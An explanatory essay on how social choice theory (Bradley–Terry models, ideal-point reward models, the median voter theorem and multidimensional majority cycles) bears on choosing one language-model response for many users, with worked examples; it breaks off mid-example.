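# Choosing one response for many users: the median voter theorem, majority cycles and spatial reward models

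## What does it mean to place users in a preference space, and when must one response serve them all?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group of people with differing preferences can reach one decision. Economists and political scientists developed it for elections and committees, and AI researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers use people's preferences between responses to adjust these models. People disagree, but the developer often has to choose one behaviour for everybody.

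Some methods represent the disagreement among users as a map. Each user and each possible response has a position on it, and users prefer the responses nearest to them. Political scientists have long studied such maps, with voters in place of users and candidates in place of responses. They found that majority voting has a stable winner if all the positions lie on one line, but usually has none in two or more dimensions, where a series of majority votes can return to an option that lost earlier. How much this matters for a language model depends on where the map comes from and whether everyone has to receive the same response.

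### From comparisons to rewards

Taste has no natural unit. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Ralph Bradley, a statistician who worked on food testing, recommends asking people to compare two samples at a time when no measuring scale exists. Text quality has no natural unit either, so an annotator, a person who judges a model's outputs, typically sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

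Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of turning such choices into numbers in 1952. (Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929, for chess players.) Each item $i$ has a positive worth $p_i$, and the probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 three times in four. Writing each worth as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, gives the equivalent form $P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Two items with equal scores each win half the time, while the higher-scored item wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

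A reward model is a neural network that computes the score $r$ for any prompt and response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build one. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and adjusts the whole network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, this means lowering $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

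If each response has a single score, the Bradley–Terry formula can explain two annotators choosing differently only as chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable. If the annotators want different things, fitting one score per response for all of them aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way.

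In a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The table gives the number of times each judge preferred each diet.

| Diet | Judge 1 (of 10) | Judge 2 (of 10) | Both (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

When the judges' counts are pooled, the diets look much the same. The test statistic for any difference is 1.07, well below the conventional threshold of about 6. Fitting separate worths for each judge raises the statistic to 9.58, just above the threshold for that test of about 9.5, and Bradley attributes this to the judges' disagreement. Thirty tastings are too few to show much about the diets themselves. But pooling hid the judges' disagreement, and the pooled model still ranks diet 2 first, although diet 2 was neither judge's outright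 favourite.

### Ideal points

The psychologist Clyde Coombs began work at Harvard in 1948–49 on a model that assumes people's preferences differ. Tversky (1992) explains in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* that the model represents people and options as points in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, the position they like best, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The model suits attributes such as temperature, where most people want some intermediate level but differ over which. It suits money poorly because nearly everyone prefers more.

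People in this model may rank the options differently, but the shared space rules some rankings out. Suppose three political candidates are placed on a left–right line. A voter on the far left ranks them from left to right, and a voter on the far right does the reverse. No voter can rank both outer candidates above the central one, because no point on the line is closer to both of them than to the central candidate. Coombs's "unfolding" technique used such missing rankings to recover the order of the options along the line, and some information about the spacing between them, from people's rankings alone.

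The modern definition covers any number of dimensions. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) calls a collection of preferences $d$-Euclidean if one can assign every voter and every alternative a point in $d$-dimensional space so that voters always prefer the alternative closer to them in straight-line distance.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought the ideal-point model to reward modelling. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, but the distances between these lists may not match how similar people find the texts. PAL therefore learns a function $f$, shared by all users, that maps each prompt and response to a point in a new space, where distance is meant to reflect human judgement.

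Users get their positions indirectly. PAL learns a small number $K$ of prototypes, which are typical ideal points $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and describes user $i$ by weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that are never negative and sum to 1. The user's ideal point is the mixture $w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_K p_K$. PAL passes this mixture through $f$ as well and takes the squared distance from there to the response. Chen and colleagues label the squared distance a "reward" although users prefer it small; an earlier version, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, concedes that "cost" would be the better word. Flipping the sign, and writing $a_i$ for the user's ideal point after the mapping, gives

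$$r_i(x) = -|a_i - f(x)|^2.$$

A reward model of this form is a spatial reward model, and the space in which $f$ places responses is a learned preference space. If the logistic function converts differences in reward into choice probabilities, the result is the Bradley–Terry model, except that each user has their own reward.

For example, suppose the space has two dimensions and $f$ maps three prototypes to $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Suppose also that $f$ is linear, so mixing before or after the mapping gives the same result. Ana's weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ put her at $(1,1)$, and Ben's weights of 0, ½ and ½ put him at $(2,2)$. Response $x$ is at $(2,1)$ and response $y$ is at $(2,2)$.

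Ana's squared distance is 1 to $x$ and 2 to $y$, so her rewards are −1 and −2. The gap of 1 means she picks $x$ with probability 73%. Ben's rewards are −1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, so he picks $y$ with probability 73%. A developer who pools equal numbers of comparisons from the two will see an even split, and a single reward fitted to that split gives $x$ and $y$ the same score. Equal scores would fit a user who is indifferent between the two responses, but Ana prefers $x$ and Ben prefers $y$.

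The algebra behind the example is useful in its own right. Expanding the squares,

$$r_i(x) - r_i(y) = 2\,a_i \cdot \big(f(x) - f(y)\big) + |f(y)|^2 - |f(x)|^2.$$

The user's position appears only in the first term, which is linear in it. In the example, the gap is 3 minus twice the user's second coordinate, so users whose second coordinate is below 1.5 lean towards $x$ and those above it lean towards $y$. In two dimensions, the users who like two responses equally lie on the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them (in more dimensions, on a flat surface). Counting the ideal points on each side shows which response more users prefer.

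PAL learns the map and the prototypes from everybody's comparisons together, and each user's weights from that user's own. A newcomer then needs only $K$ numbers. Chen and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A standard method that fits one set of preferences to everybody predicted 59% of the choices of users whose data it had seen. PAL with two prototypes predicted 93%, and 92% for new users after ten comparisons each. The result is less impressive than it looks as evidence about people. The dataset assigned preferences by length, with a majority group that always favours longer summaries and a minority that favours shorter ones, so PAL recovered a division that researchers had put there. (The figures also come from a variant of PAL that measures angles in place of distances.)

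Real datasets often contain much less disagreement. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of judgements on generated images, users who labelled the same pair disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how such data are collected, since the labels of annotators who follow a strict rubric reflect the rubric more than their own preferences. That seems right, so agreement in the data is weak evidence that users at large would agree.

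### Majorities, winners and cycles

A majority prefers response $x$ to response $y$ if more users prefer $x$ to $y$ than prefer $y$ to $x$. Each user counts once, however strong the preference. Counting labels in a dataset can give a different result. Suppose two users each pick $x$ over $y$ 55% of the time and a third picks $y$ 95% of the time. Two of the three users lean towards $x$, but a randomly drawn label has only a 38% chance of favouring $x$.

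A Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a slightly looser definition, which also admits ties.) There may not be one. Suppose someone asks whether a clause in a contract is normal, and the model could give a plain answer ($x$), an answer with sources ($y$), or a clarifying question ($z$). Nine users fall into groups of three:

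- the first group prefers $x$ to $y$ to $z$;
- the second prefers $y$ to $z$ to $x$;
- the third prefers $z$ to $x$ to $y$.

The plain answer beats the sourced answer by six votes to three, since the first and third groups both rank it higher. The sourced answer beats the clarifying question six to three, and the clarifying question beats the plain answer by the same margin. This is a majority cycle, in which each response loses to another even though every user has a consistent ranking. Whichever response the developer picks, six of the nine users would prefer the same alternative.

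The cycle disappears if the third group swaps its last two choices, so that it prefers $z$ to $y$ to $x$. The sourced answer then beats each of the others six to three and is the Condorcet winner, although only three of the nine users rank it first.

No single reward can reproduce a cycle, because no three numbers satisfy $r(x) > r(y)$, $r(y) > r(z)$ and $r(z) > r(x)$. Training still produces a ranking, and Halpern and colleagues show that under idealised conditions it ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random user prefers it to a randomly drawn comparison response, which is a different standard from winning every majority vote.

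### When each user can have their own response

An easy way to avoid the cycle is to give each group its favourite. If a system has learned every user's ideal point $a_i$, it can give each user the available response nearest to that point, without a vote. PAL is designed for this. Its personal rewards can guide the training of a model or select the best of several drafts when a user asks. Personalisation seems to solve the problem for the tone or length of a private answer, but it doesn't in other situations.

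The clearest case in which one response must serve everyone is the default for new users. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time has no recorded comparisons and so no position in the preference space. Chen and colleagues suggest starting newcomers at the average of all the users seen so far, much as a film service shows popular titles to a new account. That average already combines many users' preferences into one position, and a majority may reject it. If three users sit on a line at 0, 0 and 9, their average is 3, but two of the three would prefer a response at 0. Any behaviour that a developer fixes before personalisation begins must also serve every user, and a majority may reject that too.

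Some outputs are public or shared by a group. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a family that asks an assistant to plan the one holiday they will take together. The chapter also discusses Community Notes, a system that attaches reader-written context to posts on the social network X and shows every reader of a post the same note. This system, too, places people and texts in a learned space. It models a rating as the sum of a general level, the rater's leniency, the note's quality, and a term for how well the rater's and the note's positions match. It publishes a note if the quality term passes a threshold. Unlike majority rule, this favours notes that people on opposing sides rate well.

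Users who care about what other people receive are harder to handle. *Aggregation* calls such preferences "nosy", but they include serious concerns, such as not wanting a chatbot to give strangers instructions for building a bomb or to reveal someone else's personal data. Giving every user a personal response doesn't satisfy these preferences, because they are about the responses other people get.

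The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that letting people decide their own affairs can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. In his example, at most one of two people, a prude and a lewd person, will read a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each decides only about their own reading, the prude declines and the lewd person reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. If the book were a chatbot's response, personalisation would fail in the same way, even with only two users.

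A developer could refuse to count nosy preferences. That is reasonable for matters of taste, such as how chatty my neighbour's chatbot is. It is much less reasonable for the bomb instructions, where the harm falls on people other than the user who asked. In such cases the developer has to choose one rule for everybody, and each user's ideal point is then the rule that user would like everybody to live under.

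For defaults, public outputs and rules of this sort, the model must give a single response to $n$ users, given their ideal points $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in a learned preference space. It can produce responses at various points in the same space. The obvious candidate is a Condorcet winner, if one exists.

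## Why does majority rule give a stable answer in one dimension?

Suppose users differ in only one respect, such as how long they like an answer to be. Every response and every user's ideal point then has a position on a line. If the number of users is odd, a Condorcet winner exists under fairly mild conditions. It is the ideal point of the median user, who is in the middle when users are ordered by their ideal points.

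The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948, in a paper about committees voting on motions. He wanted to find the motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority, and he assumed that members vote for what they really prefer (Vlek, 2009, *Duncan Black*). He had in mind numerical questions such as the school-leaving age, where each member has a favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it.

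### Black's theorem

The theorem requires single-peaked preferences: of two responses on the same side of a user's ideal point, the user prefers the one closer to it. Someone whose ideal answer has 300 words prefers 400 words to 500, and 200 words to 100. They may rank 200 and 500 either way, because those lengths lie on opposite sides of 300.

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) contrasts this with the stronger assumption of Euclidean preferences, under which the same user must prefer 200 to 500 because 200 is closer to their ideal. A user who wants either a one-line answer or a full essay, but nothing in between, has two peaks, so their preferences fail even the weaker condition.

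Black's theorem states that if $n$ is odd and all users have single-peaked preferences on the same line, the median user's ideal point beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote.

To prove it, number the users from left to right, so that their ideal points satisfy $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$, and write $n = 2m+1$. The median user is number $m+1$, with $m$ users on each side. Call this user's ideal point $a_{\text{med}}$, and let $y$ be any response to the left of it.

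- The median user prefers $a_{\text{med}}$ to $y$, because $a_{\text{med}}$ is their favourite.
- The $m$ users numbered above the median user have ideal points at $a_{\text{med}}$ or further right. For each of them, $a_{\text{med}}$ is either the favourite itself or lies between $y$ and the favourite, so they prefer it to $y$ as well.

That makes at least $m+1$ of the $2m+1$ votes, a majority. If $y$ lies to the right of $a_{\text{med}}$, the same argument applies to the median user and the $m$ users numbered below them. No other response can be a Condorcet winner, since it would have to beat $a_{\text{med}}$.

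The proof never uses a comparison between responses on opposite sides of someone's ideal point. It also never uses the strength of anyone's preference. A developer who knows that preferences are single-peaked can therefore find the winner from the ideal points alone. (Anthony Downs applied the idea to elections in 1957, proposing that two parties competing for a majority converge towards the centre.)

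### The median and the mean

Suppose five users have Euclidean preferences on a scale of detail, where 0 is terse and higher numbers mean more detail. Their ideal points are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, so the median is 0.3 and the mean is 0.44.

In a vote between these two positions, users to the left of the halfway point, 0.37, prefer 0.3 and users to the right prefer 0.44. Three users are on the left and two on the right, so the median, 0.3, wins three to two.

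Suppose the last user's ideal point moves from 1.0 to 5. The mean rises to 1.24, which is more detail than any of the other four users want. The median stays at 0.3 and still beats the mean three to two.

The statistician Francis Galton made much the same argument four decades before Black, about a competition to guess the weight of an ox. In the letter *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reasoned that if each guess counts as one vote, the middle guess is the people's choice, because a majority would reject any other guess as too low or too high. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describes the cases Galton cared about, such as a jury fixing damages or a committee fixing a grant. Galton objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," a remark Pearson quotes in *Statistical Investigations*.

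In a follow-up letter, *The Ballot-Box*, Galton (1907) observes that removing one value from a list shifts the median by only half a place, but can shift the mean a great deal if the list is short. In the example, removing the user at 5 cuts the mean from 1.24 to 0.3. The two middle users are then at 0.1 and 0.3, so any median still lies in that range. This matters for a learned preference space, where an extreme position may only mean that the system has placed a user badly because it has few comparisons from them.

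Galton's data also show a limit of the argument. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds. The median guess was 1,207 and the mean was 1,197, so the mean was much closer. The number that wins a majority vote need not be the most accurate one. Questions of tone or length have no true answer, but a developer shouldn't settle factual questions by taking the median user's opinion.

### Why votes on a line cannot cycle

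Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles among the responses below the Condorcet winner, which the existence of a winner doesn't do by itself. They make majority preference transitive when the number of users is odd and no user is indifferent between two responses, so if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, then $x$ beats $z$. Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, prove this by working through the six possible left-to-right orders of three options, though there is a shorter proof.

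Suppose three responses form a cycle, and let $b$ be the one that lies between the other two on the line. Let $a$ be the response that beats $b$, and $c$ the one that $b$ beats. Since this is a cycle, $c$ beats $a$. One majority prefers $a$ to $b$, and another prefers $c$ to $a$. Any two majorities of the same users share at least one member, and that user ranks $c$ first, then $a$, then $b$. This ranking puts both outer responses above the middle one, which is impossible with single-peaked preferences. So there is no cycle, and since an odd number of users cannot tie, $x$ must beat $z$.

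Among the nine users who asked about a contract clause, one group ranked the clarifying question last, another the plain answer, and the third the sourced answer. Whichever response goes in the middle of a line, some group ranks it below both others, so no line makes all their preferences single-peaked. After the third group swapped its last two choices, nobody ranked the sourced answer last. It can then go in the middle, with the plain answer on one side and the clarifying question on the other. The median user belongs to the group that likes the sourced answer best, and that answer was indeed the Condorcet winner.

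*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences exactly when those preferences are transitive. Majority preferences on a line are transitive, so a single score per response can in principle reproduce the result of every majority vote.

Under Euclidean preferences it is easy to write that score down. Take two responses $x < y$. Users to the left of the midpoint $(x+y)/2$ prefer $x$, and users to the right prefer $y$. If the median user is on the left, so are the $m$ users numbered below, and $x$ wins with at least $m+1$ votes. If the median user is on the right, $y$ wins in the same way. So unless the median user is exactly halfway between the two, the majority always agrees with the median user, and the reward

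$$r(x) = -|x - a_{\text{med}}|$$

ranks responses as the majority does. As Miller puts it, the other $n-1$ voters "in effect disappear from view".

If someone keeps proposing alternatives to the current response, each one that wins a majority vote is closer to the median user than the response it replaces. For example, if the median user is at 0.3, a response at 0.8 loses to any response between −0.2 and 0.8. The votes can therefore never return to a response that has already lost, and if anyone proposes 0.3, no later alternative can replace it.

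Preferences that are single-peaked but not Euclidean still give a transitive majority ranking, but it may not be any user's own. Suppose four responses, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and three users who rank them as follows, best first:

- 1, 2, 3, 4;
- 2, 3, 4, 1;
- 3, 2, 1, 4.

The majority ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4. The median user is the one who likes response 2 best, and the majority also ranks it first. But the other two users outvote the median user on responses 1 and 4, because only the median user prefers 4 to 1.

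### An even number of users

With an even number of users, $n = 2m$, there are two middle ideal points, $a_m$ and $a_{m+1}$, and usually no single winner. No response in the interval from $a_m$ to $a_{m+1}$, endpoints included, loses to any other response. Users $1$ to $m$ have ideal points at or to the left of any response $y$ in this interval, so they prefer $y$ to any challenger on its right, and the challenger can win at most half the votes. The same holds for a challenger on the left.

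Any two responses inside the interval tie, with $m$ votes each. A response outside it loses to the nearer of the two middle ideal points, by at least $m+1$ votes to $m-1$. If the two middle users share an ideal point, the interval shrinks to that point, which is again a Condorcet winner.

Removing the user at 1.0 from the five-user example leaves users at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Every response from 0.1 to 0.3 is then unbeaten. For example, a vote between 0.2 and 0.3 ties two to two. According to Vlek, Black let the committee's chair decide between the two middle ideal points. A developer could likewise choose any point in the interval for other reasons, such as cost, and no majority would prefer a different response.

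Ties can keep majority votes from producing a consistent ranking. Suppose one user ranks three responses 2, 1, 3 and another ranks them 3, 2, 1. Response 1 ties with 3, and 3 ties with 2, yet both users prefer 2 to 1. No single reward can reproduce this pattern, because if 1 and 2 each had the same score as 3, they would have the same score as each other. Even with ties, outright majority wins never form a cycle.

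In a large population with many users near the middle, the interval of unbeaten responses is too short to matter. In a divided population it can be very wide. If 50 users are at 0 and 50 are at 1, every response from 0 to 1 is unbeaten. Adding one user at 0.9 makes 0.9 the Condorcet winner, while adding one at 0.1 instead would make 0.1 the winner. The median is insensitive to extreme users, but when few users are near the middle, it can depend heavily on where those few are. It is stable in the sense that no rival response can defeat it, but it can still move when the users change.

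### Choosing from a finite menu

A developer often has to choose from a few drafts, none of them exactly at the median user's ideal point. With Euclidean preferences, the majority agrees with the median user about every pair of drafts, so the draft nearest to the median user's ideal point wins.

With asymmetric preferences, the median user's favourite draft can lose. Suppose three users have ideal lengths of 200, 300 and 400 words, and the only drafts are 100 and 600 words long. The user whose ideal is 200 words is following instructions and minds a missing step much more than some extra reading, so they choose the long draft. The other two users choose the draft closer to their ideal, which is the short draft for the median user and the long draft for the user whose ideal is 400 words. The long draft therefore wins by two votes to one.

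| Ideal length | Closer draft | Draft the user prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 100 words | 600 words |
| 300 words | 100 words | 100 words |
| 400 words | 600 words | 600 words |

The 600-word draft wins by two to one, although the median user prefers the 100-word draft. If all three users had Euclidean preferences, the 100-word draft would win by the same margin.

Black's theorem still gives the right answer if the developer applies it to the drafts on the menu. Removing responses from a line cannot give any user a second peak, so preferences over the remaining drafts are still single-peaked. Each user's favourite draft replaces their ideal point, and with an odd number of users the median favourite wins. Here the favourites are 600, 100 and 600, so the median is 600.

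Looking only at the median user still lets the developer narrow the winner to two drafts, the nearest on either side of that user's ideal point. Any user's favourite draft is one of the two nearest to their ideal point on either side, or the ideal point itself if it is on the menu. Users at or to the left of the median user therefore never have a favourite beyond the first draft to the median user's right. They form a majority, so the median favourite cannot lie beyond that draft either. The same argument applies in the other direction. Asymmetry only affects which of the two drafts wins, though they may differ as much as 100 and 600 words.

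### What the median ignores

Each user has one vote, however much they care. Suppose 60 users at 0 want direct answers and 40 users at 1 want careful caveats. The median is 0. A compromise at 0.4 would lose to the median by 60 votes to 40, even if the 40 users were at 10.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses a similar 60–40 split to argue that models trained on averaged preferences will favour directness and serve the minority badly. That is right if the only choice is between direct answers and answers full of caveats. But if intermediate responses are available, averaging the users' positions gives a compromise of 0.4, while majority vote gives the larger group everything it wants.

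How much the median costs depends on how a user's loss grows with distance. For the original five users, the totals are as follows.

| Response | Total distance from users | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.87 |
| Mean, 0.44 | 1.84 | 0.77 |

The median of the users' ideal points minimises their total distance from the chosen response, while the mean minimises the total squared distance. If a response twice as far from a user's ideal is twice as bad for that user, the median is best for the group, even though it doesn't account for the intensity of their preferences. If it is four times as bad, as in a spatial reward model that uses squared distance, the mean gives the highest average reward.

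Comparisons between two responses don't easily settle which scale is correct. This is one reason to prefer the median, which depends only on the order of the users along the line. Suppose a system gets the order right but stretches the scale, so that it places five users at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 when their true positions are the squares of these numbers, 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.64 and 1. The median changes from 0.3 to 0.09, but both numbers refer to the same response. The mean changes from 0.44 to 0.348, which corresponds to about 0.59 on the learned scale, so users would get a noticeably different response.

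Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, turn this kind of ignorance into a formal argument for the median. They consider an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences over a finite list of alternatives, and a planner who may not know how voters rank anything except their favourites. A rule may select one alternative or several. They impose three conditions:

- Efficiency: the rule never selects an alternative if all voters prefer some other one.
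- Peak-robustness: if an unselected alternative could beat a selected one, given some preferences consistent with the voters' favourites, the rule must select it too.
- Tail invariance: moving only the most extreme favourites at each end doesn't change the result.

The median is the only rule that satisfies all three. A rule that selects a single alternative must select the median, because the median beats every other alternative. Nakada and Yoshimura show that a rule that selects several must select the entire line if no unselected alternative is to beat them. Efficiency allows this only if some voters' favourites are at the ends of the line. If those favourites move inwards, tail invariance requires the rule to keep selecting the entire line, which violates efficiency.

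The theorem won't persuade anyone who objects to majority rule itself, because peak-robustness already assumes that losing a majority vote is a serious defect. It is more useful to a developer who accepts majority rule but knows little beyond each user's favourite. Nakada and Yoshimura also describe a 2025 result by Kiguchi and colleagues that starts from total welfare instead and shows that the median does best on a worst-case version of that standard. This partly answers the complaint about intensity. Choosing the median also means that users cannot gain by exaggerating their positions, a property that Hervé Moulin studied in 1980.

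These defences are strongest when the developer has no reliable information about how much each user stands to lose, but sometimes the stakes are obvious. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe together may badly need caveats that most users find tiresome, and a majority vote on the default answer would remove those caveats.

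## Why does the guarantee fail in two or more dimensions, and how far can majority votes lead?

Responses usually differ in more than one respect. Suppose the first coordinate of a map measures a response's detail and the second its formality. User A, at (0, 0), wants short, casual answers. User B, at (4, 0), wants detailed, casual ones, and user C, at (2, 4), wants formal ones with moderate detail. All three have Euclidean preferences.

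The developer has three drafts: $x$ at (0.5, 1), $y$ at (3, 0) and $z$ at (2.5, 3). The table gives each user's squared distance from each draft.

| User | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 9 | 15.25 | $x$, $y$, $z$ |
| B | 13.25 | 1 | 11.25 | $y$, $z$, $x$ |
| C | 11.25 | 17 | 1.25 | $z$, $x$, $y$ |

A and C prefer $x$ to $y$, A and B prefer $y$ to $z$, and B and C prefer $z$ to $x$. So each draft beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The nine users who asked about a contract clause had the same cycle, but their rankings were arbitrary. The rankings here come from distances on a map, and ranking by distance was enough to rule out cycles on a line.

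### A different median user for each comparison

A median user decides each majority vote between two responses. On a line this is always the same person, but in the plane the person may change from one pair of responses to the next.

In a vote between any two responses $x$ and $y$, each user picks the one on their side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining $x$ and $y$. The vote therefore depends only on how far each user's ideal point lies along the direction from $x$ to $y$, so projecting the ideal points perpendicularly onto the line through $x$ and $y$ makes it one-dimensional. The median user for this comparison is the one whose projected point is in the middle of the projected points. The perpendicular to the line through that user's ideal point is a median line, which means that no more than half the ideal points lie strictly on either side of it.

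*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses median lines to test which of two responses wins a majority vote. With an odd number of users, response $x$ beats response $y$ if the median line perpendicular to the segment $xy$ lies on $x$'s side of the midpoint.

This follows from the result for Euclidean preferences on a line, where the majority agrees with the median user about every pair of responses. A tie is possible only if the median line passes through the midpoint.

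For the first pair of drafts, the direction from $x$ to $y$ is (2.5, −1). Multiplying each user's coordinates by these two numbers and adding gives 0 for A, 1 for C and 10 for B, so C is the median user. The same sum gives 0.25 for $x$, 7.5 for $y$ and 3.875 for their midpoint. C's value of 1 is below the midpoint, on $x$'s side, so $x$ wins. The other two pairs work the same way.

| Comparison | Median user | Where the median line crosses |
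|---|---|---|
| $x$ against $y$ | C | 10% of the way from $x$ to $y$ |
| $y$ against $z$ | A | 16% of the way from $y$ to $z$ |
| $z$ against $x$ | B | 38% of the way from $z$ to $x$ |

Every crossing comes before the halfway point, so the first response wins each time. C settles the first vote, A the second and B the third. No user's own preferences form a cycle, but the majority's do, because a different user settles each vote.

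### When is a response unbeaten?

With an odd number of users and Euclidean preferences, a response loses to no other exactly when every median line passes through it. Feld and colleagues trace this result to Charles Plott's 1967 work and a 1972 paper by Davis, DeGroot and Hinich.

- Suppose some median line misses the response $c$, and let $f$ be the point on that line nearest to $c$. The segment from $c$ to $f$ is perpendicular to the median line, which crosses it at $f$. That is on $f$'s side of the midpoint, so $f$ beats $c$.
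- Suppose instead that every median line passes through $c$, and take any rival $y$. The median line perpendicular to the segment $cy$ crosses it at $c$, so $c$ beats $y$.

The second step also shows that such a response is a Condorcet winner.

In the running example, each side of the triangle ABC is a median line, since it has two users on it and only one off it. The three sides have no point in common, so every response in the plane loses to some other response, and writing more drafts wouldn't produce a winner. Three users have an unbeaten response only if their ideal points lie on one straight line.

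For larger groups, Plott found a symmetry condition. One user's ideal point must be at $c$, and the other users must form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of $c$, on a straight line through it. Any line through $c$ then either separates the members of a pair or contains them both, so neither side has more than half the users and the line is a median line. With an odd number of users, there is only one median line in each direction, so every median line passes through $c$.

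(Plott's own version doesn't need Euclidean preferences. As Greinecker (2009), in *Generic Core-Emptiness in Spatial Models of Voting*, describes it, each pair must want to move away from $c$ in exactly opposite directions.)

For example, if one user is at (0, 0) and four others are at (3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1), then (0, 0) beats every other response. The users in each opposite pair are at different distances from the centre, but only their directions matter. The majority also ranks all the other responses by their closeness to (0, 0), because the median line for any comparison passes through that point. A reward model with a single score per response could therefore reproduce every majority vote, as it could on a line.

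Now suppose the central user's ideal point moves slightly, to (0.2, 0).

- The old winner, (0, 0), loses three to two to a response at (0.1, 0.1). The user who moved prefers the new response, and so do the users at (3, 0) and (0, 2).
- The moved user's new ideal point does no better. It loses three to two to (0, 0), because the users at (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1) all find it slightly too far to the right.
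- No third response can be unbeaten, since both coordinate axes are still median lines and they meet only at (0, 0).

Saari (1997) makes the same point in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* with a drawing of five voters in which one outer voter moves slightly. In both examples, a small change in one person's preferences leaves the group without a majority winner.

A weaker condition is enough when several users have exactly the same ideal point. Miller notes that fewer than half of all users must then lie strictly on each side of every line through the shared point. If three of seven users share an ideal point, the other four can be anywhere, provided no line through that point has all four strictly on one side. If the three differ even slightly, the full symmetry condition applies again.

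Such symmetry is rare. Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, state that for an odd number of voters in two or more dimensions, the arrangements with an unbeaten point have measure zero. If ideal points are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of such an arrangement is zero, as is the chance that three random points fall exactly on one line. This result doesn't measure how far a typical group is from having an unbeaten response. Three users whose ideal points are almost in a line also lack one, but their median lines nearly meet.

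Martin and colleagues also describe an asymmetry in checking whether a response is unbeaten. A single median line that misses the response (or a median hyperplane, in higher dimensions) is quick proof that another response beats it. In high-dimensional spaces, no comparably quick proof that a response is unbeaten exists, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A developer with a many-dimensional map might therefore find it very hard to confirm that a response never loses, even though it is easy to confirm that one does.

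### The exception for even numbers

With an even number of users in exactly two dimensions, an unbeaten response can still exist after users' positions change slightly. For example, if four users are at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), the diagonals cross at (2, 2), and no challenger can win more than two votes against that point. If one user moves a little, the diagonals still cross, and their new crossing point is unbeaten.

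The response at (2, 2) is unbeaten, but it is not a Condorcet winner because it only ties with some rivals. For example, a vote between (2, 2) and (2, 1) splits two to two, so if the current response is (2, 1), a direct vote can't replace it with (2, 2).

Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that a finite chain of majority votes can lead from any starting point to the unbeaten point. The result holds for an even number of at least four Euclidean voters when there is only one unbeaten point, it lies in the interior of the space, and it is nobody's ideal point. In the square, for example, (1.5, 1.5) beats (2, 1) by three votes to one, and (2, 2) then beats (1.5, 1.5) by three to one.

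This result depends on the geometry. Fiorina and Shepsle's *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1980) gives an example with four voters and five options that have no positions on a map. One option is unbeaten but ties with all the others, so no chain of majority wins leads to it.

The exception is narrow. In the square, adding a fifth user anywhere except (2, 2) leaves no response unbeaten. According to Martin and colleagues, the probability that an even-sized group in the plane has an unbeaten point falls rapidly towards zero as the group grows, and in three or more dimensions, arrangements with an unbeaten point have measure zero for even-sized groups as well as odd-sized ones.

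### From any response to any other

If every response loses to some other response, a series of majority votes can continue forever. It can also leave the sensible region among the users' ideal points.

The starting response is (2, 1.33), the average of the three ideal points in the running example. User A prefers every response inside the circle that is centred on A and passes through the starting point, and B prefers every response inside the corresponding circle around B. The two circles cross again at (2, −1.33), the mirror image of the starting point in the line AB. Both users prefer the responses in the lens where the circles overlap. A response at (2, −1.2) is just inside the far tip of the lens, so A and B both vote for it over the starting response.

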